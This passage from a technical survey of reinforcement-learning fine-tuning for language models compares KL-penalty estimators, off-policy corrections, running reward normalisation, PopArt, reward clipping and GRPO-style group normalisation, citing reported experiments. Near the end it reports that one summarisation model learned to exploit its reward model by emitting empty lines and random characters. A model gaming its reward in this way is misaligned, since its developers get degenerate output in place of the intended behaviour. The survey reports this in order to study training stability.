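Liu and colleagues compared the loss-based versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model, using about 7,300 problems and a large β of 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss was almost the same as training without a penalty. Both k2 and k3 kept the reward lower, which shows that they restrained the policy. Of the two, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model and produced steadier rewards and response lengths.

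Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, testing k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Estimator and placement | Result in training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β |
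| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With k1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every β except 0.1. The Qwen model was unstable at β = 1, but the paper's statements about its stability at 0.1 and 0.3 conflict. Liu and colleagues saw no such instability. The findings are compatible, since zero-mean noise may or may not be large enough to disrupt a particular run. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to its bias and variance. The yes/no example suggests a more specific cause, namely that the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model.

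Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. The table shows the average relative improvement at β = 0.05.

| Model | Mathematics tests | Physics, chemistry and biology tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use correct gradients by default. In a further test that supports this conclusion, they put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the full gradient. At β = 0.1, this also beat k3 in the loss alone. Using k3 in both places gave the best results on the science tests, while k1 in the reward did best on mathematics.

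Two penalties with the same β can still differ in strength. In the yes/no example, k3 in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference model about 35% harder than the correct gradient does. Shah and colleagues found that a smaller β improved results for both versions, so some of k1's advantage may come from a weaker penalty. Their measurements fit this explanation: the policy trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy and had moved further from the reference model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. However, they say these measurements do not directly explain the difference in performance. Tang and Munos compared the penalties at equal divergence, which is fairer, and found almost no difference while the divergence was small.

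In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Shah and colleagues trained did best with no penalty. Like the other two groups, they used answers that a program could check. Rewards based on such checks are harder to exploit than those from a learned reward model, so the experiments are better evidence about stability than about protection from a faulty reward.

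Results for diffusion language models conflict. *MDPO* found little difference between k2 and k3, but an ablation in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found k3 unstable and k2 smooth throughout training. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control. The method in the 2025 paper treats a whole text as one action, so log ratios add up over the text and ρ can become far more extreme than for a single token.

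### Rollouts from an older policy

The derivations so far assume that the current policy generated the rollouts. In practice, programs often take several gradient steps on each batch, and large systems generate rollouts while training continues, so the samples come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the result estimates neither direction of the KL divergence if the tokens did not come from the current policy.

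The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each sample's contribution by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

The correction weights each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that sampled it, so a token that is now half as likely counts half as much. PPO already multiplies advantages by this ratio and limits its effect, so a KL penalty in the reward is corrected automatically. A penalty added as a separate loss term needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues report that implementations commonly omit. They recommend converting the loss into the equivalent multiplier of $\nabla\ln\pi$, then applying PPO's ratio and limit to that multiplier.

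*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps GRPO's loss term and multiplies k3 by $w$. This also corrects the gradient. The product is

$$w\,k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - w - w\ln\rho.$$

The first term does not depend on the current policy, so its gradient is zero. Differentiating the other two gives $-w\,\nabla\ln\pi$ and $w\,\nabla\ln\pi - w\ln\rho\,\nabla\ln\pi$. Two terms cancel, leaving $w\,k_1\,\nabla\ln\pi$, the correct gradient for that token. The program has to differentiate $w$ as well as k3, because if it treats $w$ as a fixed number, the penalty still minimises the swapped divergence. The correction therefore matters even on the first update after sampling, when $w$ equals 1.

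The correction has the greatest effect on tokens that the current policy makes far less likely than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 50%, the older policy gave it 1% and the current policy gives it 0.1%. Without the correction, k3 in the loss multiplies $\nabla\ln\pi$ by −499. With it, the multiplier is 0.1 × ln(0.002), or −0.62. *DeepSeek-V3.2* justifies the correction by arguing that such extreme multipliers produce noisy updates that gradually degrade the model's writing. DeepSeek also used three other measures to stabilise training, at least one of them carried over from earlier models, so one cannot tell from the model's success how much this correction contributed.

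*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each version of the penalty needs when rollouts come from an older policy. As Shah and colleagues explain, multiplying either k1 or k3 by the token's ratio gives the correct gradient for that token. It does not fully correct the penalty for the whole response, because the older policy also generated the preceding text. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens, but this product varies enormously. For 500 tokens, it is about 145 if every ratio is 1.01 and less than 0.01 if every ratio is 0.99.

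Penalising the squared log ratio of a whole response avoids the need for these weights. Under the optimal policy, the reward minus β times k1 is the same for every response, so subtracting that constant as a baseline makes the update zero for every sample, whichever policy produced it. Tang and Munos note that no other penalty, when applied to samples from an older policy, leaves the optimum unchanged in this way.

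Shah and colleagues tested all four versions on outdated rollouts without a full correction. They trained Qwen3 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with rollouts lagging by up to 5, 10 or 20 updates and a β of only 0.005. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a lag of 10, the same two versions were stable, and k1 in the reward again scored higher on every test. A weak penalty can therefore help with outdated rollouts even on tasks where the reward is reliable. The best strength still depends on the task, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

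## Running normalisation of the reward scale

The KL penalty comes in nats, but the reward it competes with comes in an arbitrary unit, and that unit can change while the policy trains. A retrained reward model may give larger numbers than the previous version did, or the policy may find a kind of response that scores far above anything it produced before. Many systems therefore rescale the reward before the policy learns from it:

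$$\tilde r = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here μ sets the zero of the reward scale and σ sets its unit. Some systems fix both before reinforcement learning begins. Others keep running estimates across batches, instead of computing new ones for each group or batch of rollouts.

| Scheme | What it subtracts | What it divides by | When the numbers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on reference-model samples | Mean reward of the samples | Their standard deviation | When the reward model changes |
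| Centring on human-written answers | Mean reward of those answers | Nothing | Never |
| Cumulative statistics | Mean of all rewards so far | Their standard deviation | With every sample, by less and less |
| Exponential moving average | Mean of recent rewards | Their standard deviation | With every sample, at a constant rate |
| Return scaling | Nothing | Standard deviation of discounted returns | With every step |
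| PopArt | Mean of the value network's targets | Their standard deviation | With every update, along with the value network's last layer |

### Calibration before training

Ziegler and colleagues sampled responses from the reference model and rescaled the reward model so that their rewards had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Hugging Face gives the arithmetic from the original code, which multiplies the raw reward by a gain $g$ and adds a bias $b$:

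$$g = \frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}}{\sigma_{\text{sample}}}, \qquad b = \mu_{\text{target}} - g\,\mu_{\text{sample}}.$$

If the sampled responses have a mean reward of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, the gain is 0.25 and the bias is −0.75. A response with a raw reward of 7 has a normalised reward of 1.

The code calibrates the reward model before fitting it to the comparisons and again afterwards. The second calibration changes the reward scale set by the fit. In this example, a rescaled difference of 1 equals a raw difference of 4, so it corresponds to a predicted preference of 98%, whereas a raw difference of 1 corresponds to 73%.

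The reference model never changes, so every version of the reward model can be normalised against it. This was useful in the summarisation tasks, where Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during reinforcement learning and retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining started with a new random final layer, so without normalisation each version could have had a different scale. The policy's rewards can still drift away from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 as it improves. If their mean reaches 2, the policy's responses score on average two standard deviations above the reference model's.

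Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards without rescaling them, by subtracting the mean reward of human-written summaries. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. A positive reward then means that a response scored higher than the human-written ones did on average.

The zero point of the reward scale matters mainly to the value network, whose predictions usually start near zero. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the Atari game Skiing, where every step brings a large negative reward. The value network could take 500 million frames to get its average prediction right. Starting its output at the average return instead of zero sped up learning, and the agent passed human level within about 2 billion frames.

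### Running statistics and their lag

A running estimate needs no samples in advance. The standard method, Welford's algorithm, stores a count $n$, a mean μ and a sum of squared deviations $M$. For each new reward $r$, it computes

$$n \leftarrow n+1,\quad \delta = r-\mu,\quad \mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\delta}{n},\quad M \leftarrow M + \delta\,(r-\mu),\quad \sigma^2 = \frac{M}{n},$$

where the last product uses the updated mean. For rewards of 2, 4 and 9, the mean goes from 2 to 3 to 5, $M$ goes from 0 to 2 to 26, and the final standard deviation is 2.9. Storing all three rewards and calculating at the end would give the same answer.

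imitation's *Reward Networks*, a page of the library's documentation, describes a wrapper that normalises rewards by their running mean and variance. It acts only on the rewards that go to the policy, so the reward model itself still trains on its raw outputs. By default, every request for rewards updates the statistics. Even a request made for evaluation would shift them, unless the user turns updating off.

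Cumulative statistics react slowly because old rewards keep their full weight. Suppose the reward has a spread of $\sigma_1$ for $n$ samples and then $\sigma_2$ for $m$ samples, with no change in the mean. The running variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 = \frac{n\,\sigma_1^2 + m\,\sigma_2^2}{n+m}.$$

If the standard deviation of the raw rewards doubles from 1 to 2 after 100,000 samples, then 10,000 samples later the running variance is 1.27 and the running standard deviation is only about 1.13. The policy then receives rewards with a standard deviation of about 1.8 instead of the intended 1. This falls to within 10% of the intended value about 332,000 samples after the change.

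An exponential moving average forgets old data at a constant rate α:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha r,\qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\nu + \alpha r^2,\qquad \sigma^2 = \nu-\mu^2.$$

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that cumulative statistics are the special case in which α is 1/t at sample t. The table compares the two after the same doubling, with α at 0.0001 for the moving average.

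| Samples since the change | Cumulative deviation | Spread the policy sees | Moving-average deviation | Spread the policy sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.97 | 1.13 | 1.76 |
| 10,000 | 1.13 | 1.77 | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| 100,000 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.93 | 1.04 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A rising mean causes a different error, because the cumulative standard deviation includes the change in the mean as well as the variation around it. Suppose the policy improves, so that the first half of all rewards has a mean of 0 and the second half a mean of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The cumulative standard deviation is then 1.80, and dividing by it reduces the standard deviation of new rewards to 0.55.

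The moving average limits the effect of outliers. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if the statistics include a new value before it is normalised, the result cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ in size, whatever the data. With α at 0.0001, the limit is about 100. In the extreme case, every earlier value is zero and a value $X$ arrives. The mean becomes $\alpha X$ and the standard deviation becomes $X\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, so $X$ cancels when its difference from the mean is divided by the standard deviation.

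This protection shrinks the ordinary rewards that follow an outlier. After a reward of a million, the running standard deviation is about 10,000, so a reward of 1 is scaled to 0.0001. If ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the outlier still accounts for half the running variance 184,000 samples later.

A faster average recovers sooner but distorts the rewards. With α at 0.5, every normalised value stays between −1 and 1, but van Hasselt and colleagues show that normally distributed values have a very different distribution after normalisation. This happens because each value has too much influence on the mean and standard deviation used to normalise it.

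### Dividing by the spread of returns

In simulated control, the value network predicts the return, the discounted sum of rewards still to come, which can be much larger than any single reward. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, describe how a standard PPO program handles this. It keeps a discounted sum of the rewards received so far and divides each reward by the running deviation of that sum:

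$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \frac{r_t}{\sigma(R)}.$$

Suppose successive rewards are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The standard deviation of $R$ is then $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$, or about 7.1. The program divides each reward by this value, which reduces the standard deviation of the rewards to about 0.14 and that of the returns to about 1. If it divided by the standard deviation of the rewards instead, the returns would still have a standard deviation of about 7.1.

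The method does not subtract a mean, so it avoids the change in incentives that centring can cause when episodes vary in length. By contrast, the wrapper in the `imitation` library centres the rewards and divides them by their own standard deviation.

Schaul and colleagues argue that neither deviation works for every task. The deviation of rewards ignores the discount factor and any constant in every reward, although a constant of 1 per step adds up to a return of nearly 100 when γ is 0.99. The deviation of returns is the same for a smooth sequence of returns and for a shuffled one with large jumps, although the jumps are harder to predict. Their own method leaves the rewards alone and divides the value network's errors by σ, where

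$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

$G$ is the return, and $\gamma$ varies because it drops to zero when an episode ends. If every reward is 1, the first term is zero, but the second still gives a usable scale.

A language model usually gets one score per response, so there are few rewards to add up. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) scales the reward by dividing the score by the standard deviation of past scores.

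### PopArt

Updating the statistics leaves the value network's predictions on the old scale. If σ doubles, a situation worth 10 is now worth 5, but the network still predicts 10. Until it relearns, every action in that situation looks about 5 worse than it is.

PopArt, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, corrects the network at the moment the statistics change. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network computes a normalised prediction from its last hidden activations $h$ and converts it back to the original unit:

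$$V = \sigma\,(w\cdot h + b) + \mu.$$

When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, PopArt replaces the last layer's weights and bias with

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the normalised prediction is 3, so the value is also 3. The statistics then change to μ′ = 1 and σ′ = 2. Without a correction, the value would become 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The correction changes the normalised prediction to (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which keeps the value at 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

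van Hasselt and colleagues tested the correction on a small regression problem. A network learned to convert binary codes into numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example had the target 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed tiny steps to survive the large targets and barely learned between them. Normalisation without the correction allowed steps ten times larger, but errors on the small numbers rose after each large target. PopArt did much better than either. Because changing the statistics no longer disturbed the predictions, its best averaging rate was also about 3,000 times faster than without the correction.

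The same freedom can be harmful when one reward is an extreme outlier. In the Atari game Asterix, the score counter resets on reaching a million, so the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that PopArt's scale fluctuated and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while their own method, which uses statistics from the whole of training, remained stable. They ran PopArt with untuned default settings, so a slower average might have avoided the collapses.

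### What a steady scale does to learning

Normalisation helps mainly by keeping the value network's targets, and hence the size of its updates, within a narrow range. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that, with plain gradient descent, doubling the targets quadruples the update to the earlier layers. This is because the update depends on the product of the prediction error and the final layer's weights, which both grow in proportion to the targets.

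*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* measured the effect of PopArt normalisation on 57 Atari games. With raw rewards, the typical gradient size varied by more than six orders of magnitude across 95% of the games, so no single learning rate could suit them all. With PopArt, it varied by less than two.

PPO's limit on policy changes does not remove the problem. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the probability ratio starts at 1 on each batch, so this limit does not restrain the first gradient step. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) shows the effect of one oversized step in a toy task with a narrow peak of reward and pure noise elsewhere. The policy moved quickly to the peak, then jumped away after about ten updates and wandered. It jumped because its range of actions had shrunk, which made it very sensitive to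 unusual samples, but larger rewards would enlarge the same step.

The reward scale also affects how quickly the value network can learn in common PPO code. Engstrom and colleagues note that this code discourages each of the network's predictions from moving more than a set distance from its previous value. The limit is the same number as for the probability ratio, typically 0.2, but here it is in units of return. Moving a prediction from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 0.2 would take 5,000 batches, whereas a handful is enough if the returns have a spread of about 1.

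The drawback is that normalisation keeps the learning signal at a constant size even when little is left to learn. Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Early in training, the responses vary widely in quality and the rewards have a standard deviation of 2, so errors make up 6% of the variance. Later, nearly all the responses are good, the real differences in quality have a standard deviation of only 0.1, and errors make up 96% of the variance.

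| | Total spread of rewards | Spread of errors after dividing by the current deviation | Spread of errors after dividing by the original deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.25 |

Normalising with up-to-date statistics makes the errors affect the policy about four times as strongly as before, whereas a one-off calibration lets the updates shrink. Cumulative statistics help here because they lag. If the early phase lasted 100,000 samples, the running standard deviation is still 1.91 after 10,000 samples of the late phase, and the normalised errors have a spread of only 0.26.

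Schaul and colleagues demonstrated this noise amplification in a simpler setting. They trained a linear model whose correct output was always zero and divided its errors by their own recent size. Learning was faster at first, but as the errors shrank, the scaling magnified what remained and the error jumped a thousandfold. This cycle repeated indefinitely, whereas ordinary training on the same problem converged. Their method avoids this by using statistics of rewards and returns, which do not shrink just because the value network becomes more accurate. Rewards can still become less varied once a policy settles on one kind of response, so a reward-based scale offers less protection in that case.

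### What Adam already cancels

Most of these systems train with the Adam optimiser, which has a normalisation of its own. For each parameter, Adam keeps a moving average $m$ of the gradient and a moving average $v$ of its square, and changes the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v + \epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by 10, so the step stays the same as long as ε is negligible. A constant rescaling of the reward therefore makes little difference to a network whose gradient depends on the reward alone.

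When gradients are small, ε limits how much Adam cancels the reward scale. For a parameter with a steady gradient equal to ε, Adam takes half a full step. With rewards ten times smaller, it takes 9% of a full step, and with rewards ten times larger, 91%. Schaul and colleagues measured the same pattern on 12 Atari games with ε at 0.001. Losses above about 1 all produced updates of similar size, while smaller losses produced smaller updates.

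The way a program applies ε can also matter. Hugging Face found that, with the same ε setting, PyTorch's version of Adam effectively uses a much smaller ε early in training than TensorFlow's. In its reproduction of the 2019 language-model code, the PyTorch version had moved the policy about six times as far as the TensorFlow version, in approximate KL divergence, after two passes through the first batch of data. With the larger GPT-2 XL model, the divergence from the reference model spiked, reaching 17.5 in one run.

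Adam also needs time to adjust. With the usual averaging rates of 0.9 for $m$ and 0.999 for $v$, a sudden tenfold increase in a steady gradient makes the steps grow to about five times their normal size within 20 updates. They then gradually return to normal as the denominator grows.

Adam also cannot correct the balance between terms in one loss, such as the reward and an entropy bonus, because dividing the total by its typical size leaves their ratio unchanged. Schaul and colleagues found that their scaling greatly improved performance when one network had to learn ten value functions, with different discount factors and both clipped and unclipped rewards. It made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value function.

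### Clipping changes the task

Programs often clip rewards as well, replacing any value outside a range with the nearest limit. Unlike normalisation with fixed statistics, clipping does not preserve the relative size of reward differences.

DQN, a deep learning system that played Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it counts no more than a pellet. The agent therefore learns to collect as many rewards as it can, regardless of their size. When van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with PopArt, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

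Removing reward clipping did not help in every game. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot a valuable mothership and advance quickly, but the clipped agent scored more in the long run by shooting at anything that moved. Across the 57 games, PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32, with a median gain of 0.4% and a mean gain of 34%. Schaul and colleagues later found that clipping gave the best mean score of the scaling methods they compared on a single-value agent. Collecting many rewards of any size works well in most Atari games, although clipping makes some, such as Skiing and Bowling, impossible to solve.

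The effect of a clipping limit depends on the scale of the rewards. PPO programs for simulated control usually clip at 5 or 10 after scaling, which affects only rare outliers. Zheng and colleagues tried much tighter limits on language-model rewards, after subtracting the mean and dividing by the deviation:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right).$$

Zheng and colleagues tested several clipping limits, including δ = 0.3. If the rewards were normally distributed, this limit would clip 76% of them to either −0.3 or 0.3. The policy would learn which responses were above average but very little about by how much. Tight limits made training steadier than ordinary PPO. With looser limits, the policy changed more and reached higher rewards, but higher rewards did not reliably mean better responses in human evaluation. Zheng and colleagues concluded that it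 is difficult to find the best limit in a few trials, and they recommended a loose limit combined with other constraints on the policy.

### Why the experiments disagree

The measured benefit of reward scaling ranges from large to none, largely because experiments start from different raw scales. Running normalisation brings rewards to a suitable scale and keeps adjusting them as they change. Comparing it only with poorly scaled raw rewards cannot separate these two effects.

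In the best-known ablation, Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots on two tasks with all 16 combinations of four additions to PPO: reward scaling, value clipping, a special initialisation and a falling learning rate. For each combination, they searched for the best learning rate and used five random seeds. Reward scaling was necessary for the highest scores they found. The search makes it unlikely that a different learning rate could have replaced the scaling. However, they compared scaling only with raw rewards, not with rewards divided by a well-chosen constant, so the experiment does not show that the scale has to keep changing.

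The same paper's main scores compare PPO with and without a full set of code-level additions, so they do not isolate the effect of reward scaling. PPO scored 3,292 with the additions and 2,735 without them on Walker2d, and 806 with them and 674 without them on Humanoid. The additions included reward clipping, which the ablation did not test separately.

Other results suggest that a constant scale can work just as well when it already suits the system. In the single-value experiment by Schaul and colleagues, the baseline effectively used a constant scale of 1 across all 57 games and performed about as well as the scaled agent. They attribute this largely to the Adam optimiser, and their starting agent was already well tuned. The comparison used one run per game, so it could have missed small differences.

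Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, varied the reward scale in Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. Luo trained A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, with and without PopArt after multiplying all the rewards by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. Each score below summarises 12 runs, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

| Reward multiplier | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
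|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt fixed training when the rewards were far too large, made it slightly worse when they were already suitable, and had no effect when they were far too small. The last result is surprising because PopArt is meant to adapt to rewards of any size. Luo checked that the measured deviation never fell to the minimum the program allows, so that limit did not cause the failure. PopArt may have normalised the value network's targets but left the policy's advantages tiny, so that other terms in the loss outweighed them.

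Running statistics did help with small rewards in a second experiment, which used Disco103, a learning rule produced by an automated search. Disco103 keeps moving averages of its advantages and prediction errors. With rewards multiplied by 0.01, it scored 0.98 normally but only 0.01 when Luo held these averages fixed. With multipliers of 0.1 and above, it scored at least 0.99 even when the averages were fixed. As in the first experiment, adaptation made a difference only when the original scale was unsuitable. Both experiments used known game rewards, so neither tested the effect of errors in a learned reward model.

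Zheng and colleagues found little benefit from scaling alone for language models. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a subset of their Chinese data, dividing rewards by their running deviation left the training curves much the same. They contrast this with the result of Engstrom and colleagues, but differences between the settings could explain the conflict. A simulated robot collects rewards over hundreds of steps, so its returns can be far larger than a single score for a response. Adam, together with the per-batch normalisation of advantages common in PPO programs, would also cancel much of a constant change in scale.

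Zheng and colleagues' final recipe still normalises and clips rewards using their historical mean and variance, then subtracts the KL penalty. Training was stable for 10,000 steps. They regard the KL penalty as critical to that stability, so the result is weak evidence that normalisation helps.

Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) report a much larger effect in *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO on court rulings. At first the policy learned to exploit the reward model by writing empty lines, random characters and unfinished words, and its KL divergence spiked. After they normalised the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at the start of training, training became much more stable, though slow.

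The summaries themselves improved little, if at all. The model's score on ROUGE-1, which automatically measures word overlap with human summaries, fell from 0.283 before reinforcement learning to 0.269 after it. A legal expert ranked summaries of 25 rulings from five models and gave this model an average rank of 2.20, compared with 2.36 for the version without reinforcement learning.

This is a before-and-after report of a one-off calibration, not a controlled comparison. At most, it is evidence for choosing a suitable scale at the start, not for updating it continuously. If the raw rewards had a spread well above 1, the calibration also strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward, which alone could explain the greater stability and slower learning.

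## Normalising within a group or a batch of rollouts

Running statistics pool rewards from different prompts and stages of training, so they can correct the overall scale of a reward model, but not the separate constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics, instead normalises rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. The group's average reward replaces the value network, which saves memory and computation.

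In a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Programs usually add a tiny constant to σ so that they never divide by zero. Subtracting μ removes any constant that the reward model adds for the prompt, and dividing by σ removes the unit of reward.

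Related methods use a different baseline or divisor. The table shows the advantages that five methods give for a batch of two prompts with eight responses each. A program scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Four responses to the first prompt are right, as are seven responses to the second. Each pair of numbers shows the advantage of a right answer, then that of a wrong one.

| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | 4 right, 4 wrong | 7 right, 1 wrong |
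|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Group mean | Group deviation | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | Nothing | +0.57, −0.57 | +0.14, −1.00 |
| Dr. GRPO | Group mean | Nothing | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.125, −0.875 |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch deviation | +0.67, −1.48 | +0.67, −1.48 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | Group mean | Batch deviation | +1.18, −1.18 | +0.29, −2.06 |

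RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", after the basic policy-gradient algorithm. It leaves a response's own reward out of its baseline, so the baseline does not depend on the response and the average update stays correct. Dr. GRPO's advantages differ from RLOO's only by a constant factor. If $b_i$ is the mean of the other rewards, then the group's rewards add up to $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, and so

$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

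With eight responses the factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate makes up for.

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) normalises over the whole batch, which typically holds 1,024 responses or more. The basic version needs only one response per prompt, so a batch can cover more prompts. But its baseline doesn't depend on the prompt, so in the table a right answer earns +0.67 whether the prompt was easy or hard. With a learned reward model, if a prompt's rewards all happen to be high, even its worst response would score above the baseline. For multi-step tasks, Hu and colleagues therefore subtract the group mean, then divide by the batch standard deviation.

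### Small differences become full-size signals

Group division preserves the order and relative spacing of the rewards but discards the size of the gaps between them. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. If the reward model's errors are around 0.01, the ranking in the second group is mostly noise, but its advantages are as large as those in the first. If both groups are in one batch, batch division gives the best response an advantage of 1.90 in the first group and 0.02 in the second. Because GRPO adds its KL penalty separately, group division also makes the penalty's strength relative to the reward vary from prompt to prompt.

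According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), group division gives every group with unequal rewards the same sum of squared advantages, while batch division makes each group's sum proportional to its share of the reward variance. The paper studies language models that make recommendations, with rewards estimated from a limited number of people. When two recommendations are nearly tied, chance differences in who responded can determine which one gets a full-size positive advantage.

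Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed the division for this reason when they trained Llama models with a learned reward model. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 48.7% with GRPO. They also rewarded responses for differing from one another, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the division alone.

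The problem with a near-zero standard deviation in a group is that dividing by it turns a trivial difference in reward into an update of ordinary size. Hu and colleagues overstate the danger when they warn that advantages explode, because no advantage in a group of eight can exceed √7, or about 2.65, however small the deviation. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation allows much larger advantages. If 99% of a batch of 1,024 responses are right, the deviation is about 0.1, and each wrong answer has an advantage near −10.

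A small bonus reward can cause the same problem as noise. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents that rarely succeed at long tasks and receive a small reward for prediction. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes those differences as large as the difference between success and failure. In these experiments, the bonus was catastrophic with this division and harmless without it.

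The division can also distort a noise-free reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight language model, to forecast events. Its rewards were proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the forecasts in a group cluster around 70%. If the event happens, the higher forecasts score slightly better. If it doesn't happen, the lower forecasts score better, and under the Brier score (based on squared error) the gap is 2.3 times as large. Since the event is 2.3 times as likely to happen as not, the two effects cancel and the forecasts stay at 70%. Group division makes both gaps the same size, so the more likely outcome has more influence overall and the forecasts drift towards 100%.

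*AlphaBet* found the same kind of drift in practice. With the division, forecasts became too extreme and scored progressively worse under both scoring rules, while the model's accuracy at picking the most likely outcome stayed about the same.

### Whether the division favours easy and hard prompts

Dr. GRPO omits dividing by σ because its designers argued that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts, which they call a difficulty bias. When nearly all the answers to a prompt are right, or nearly all are wrong, σ is small, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages.

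In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) test this by calculating the whole update for a prompt instead of each answer's advantage separately. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, so that $\mu = k/G$ and $\sigma^2 = \mu(1-\mu)$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the right answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones.

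1. Each right answer has an advantage of $(1-\mu)/\sigma$, and each wrong answer has one of $-\mu/\sigma$.
2. Right answers make up a fraction μ of the group, so they contribute $\mu(1-\mu)\,\bar s_+/\sigma$ to the average update. Wrong answers contribute $-(1-\mu)\mu\,\bar s_-/\sigma$.
3. Since $\mu(1-\mu) = \sigma^2$, the update is $\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$.

Without the division, the same steps give $\sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. The table shows both multipliers for groups of eight.

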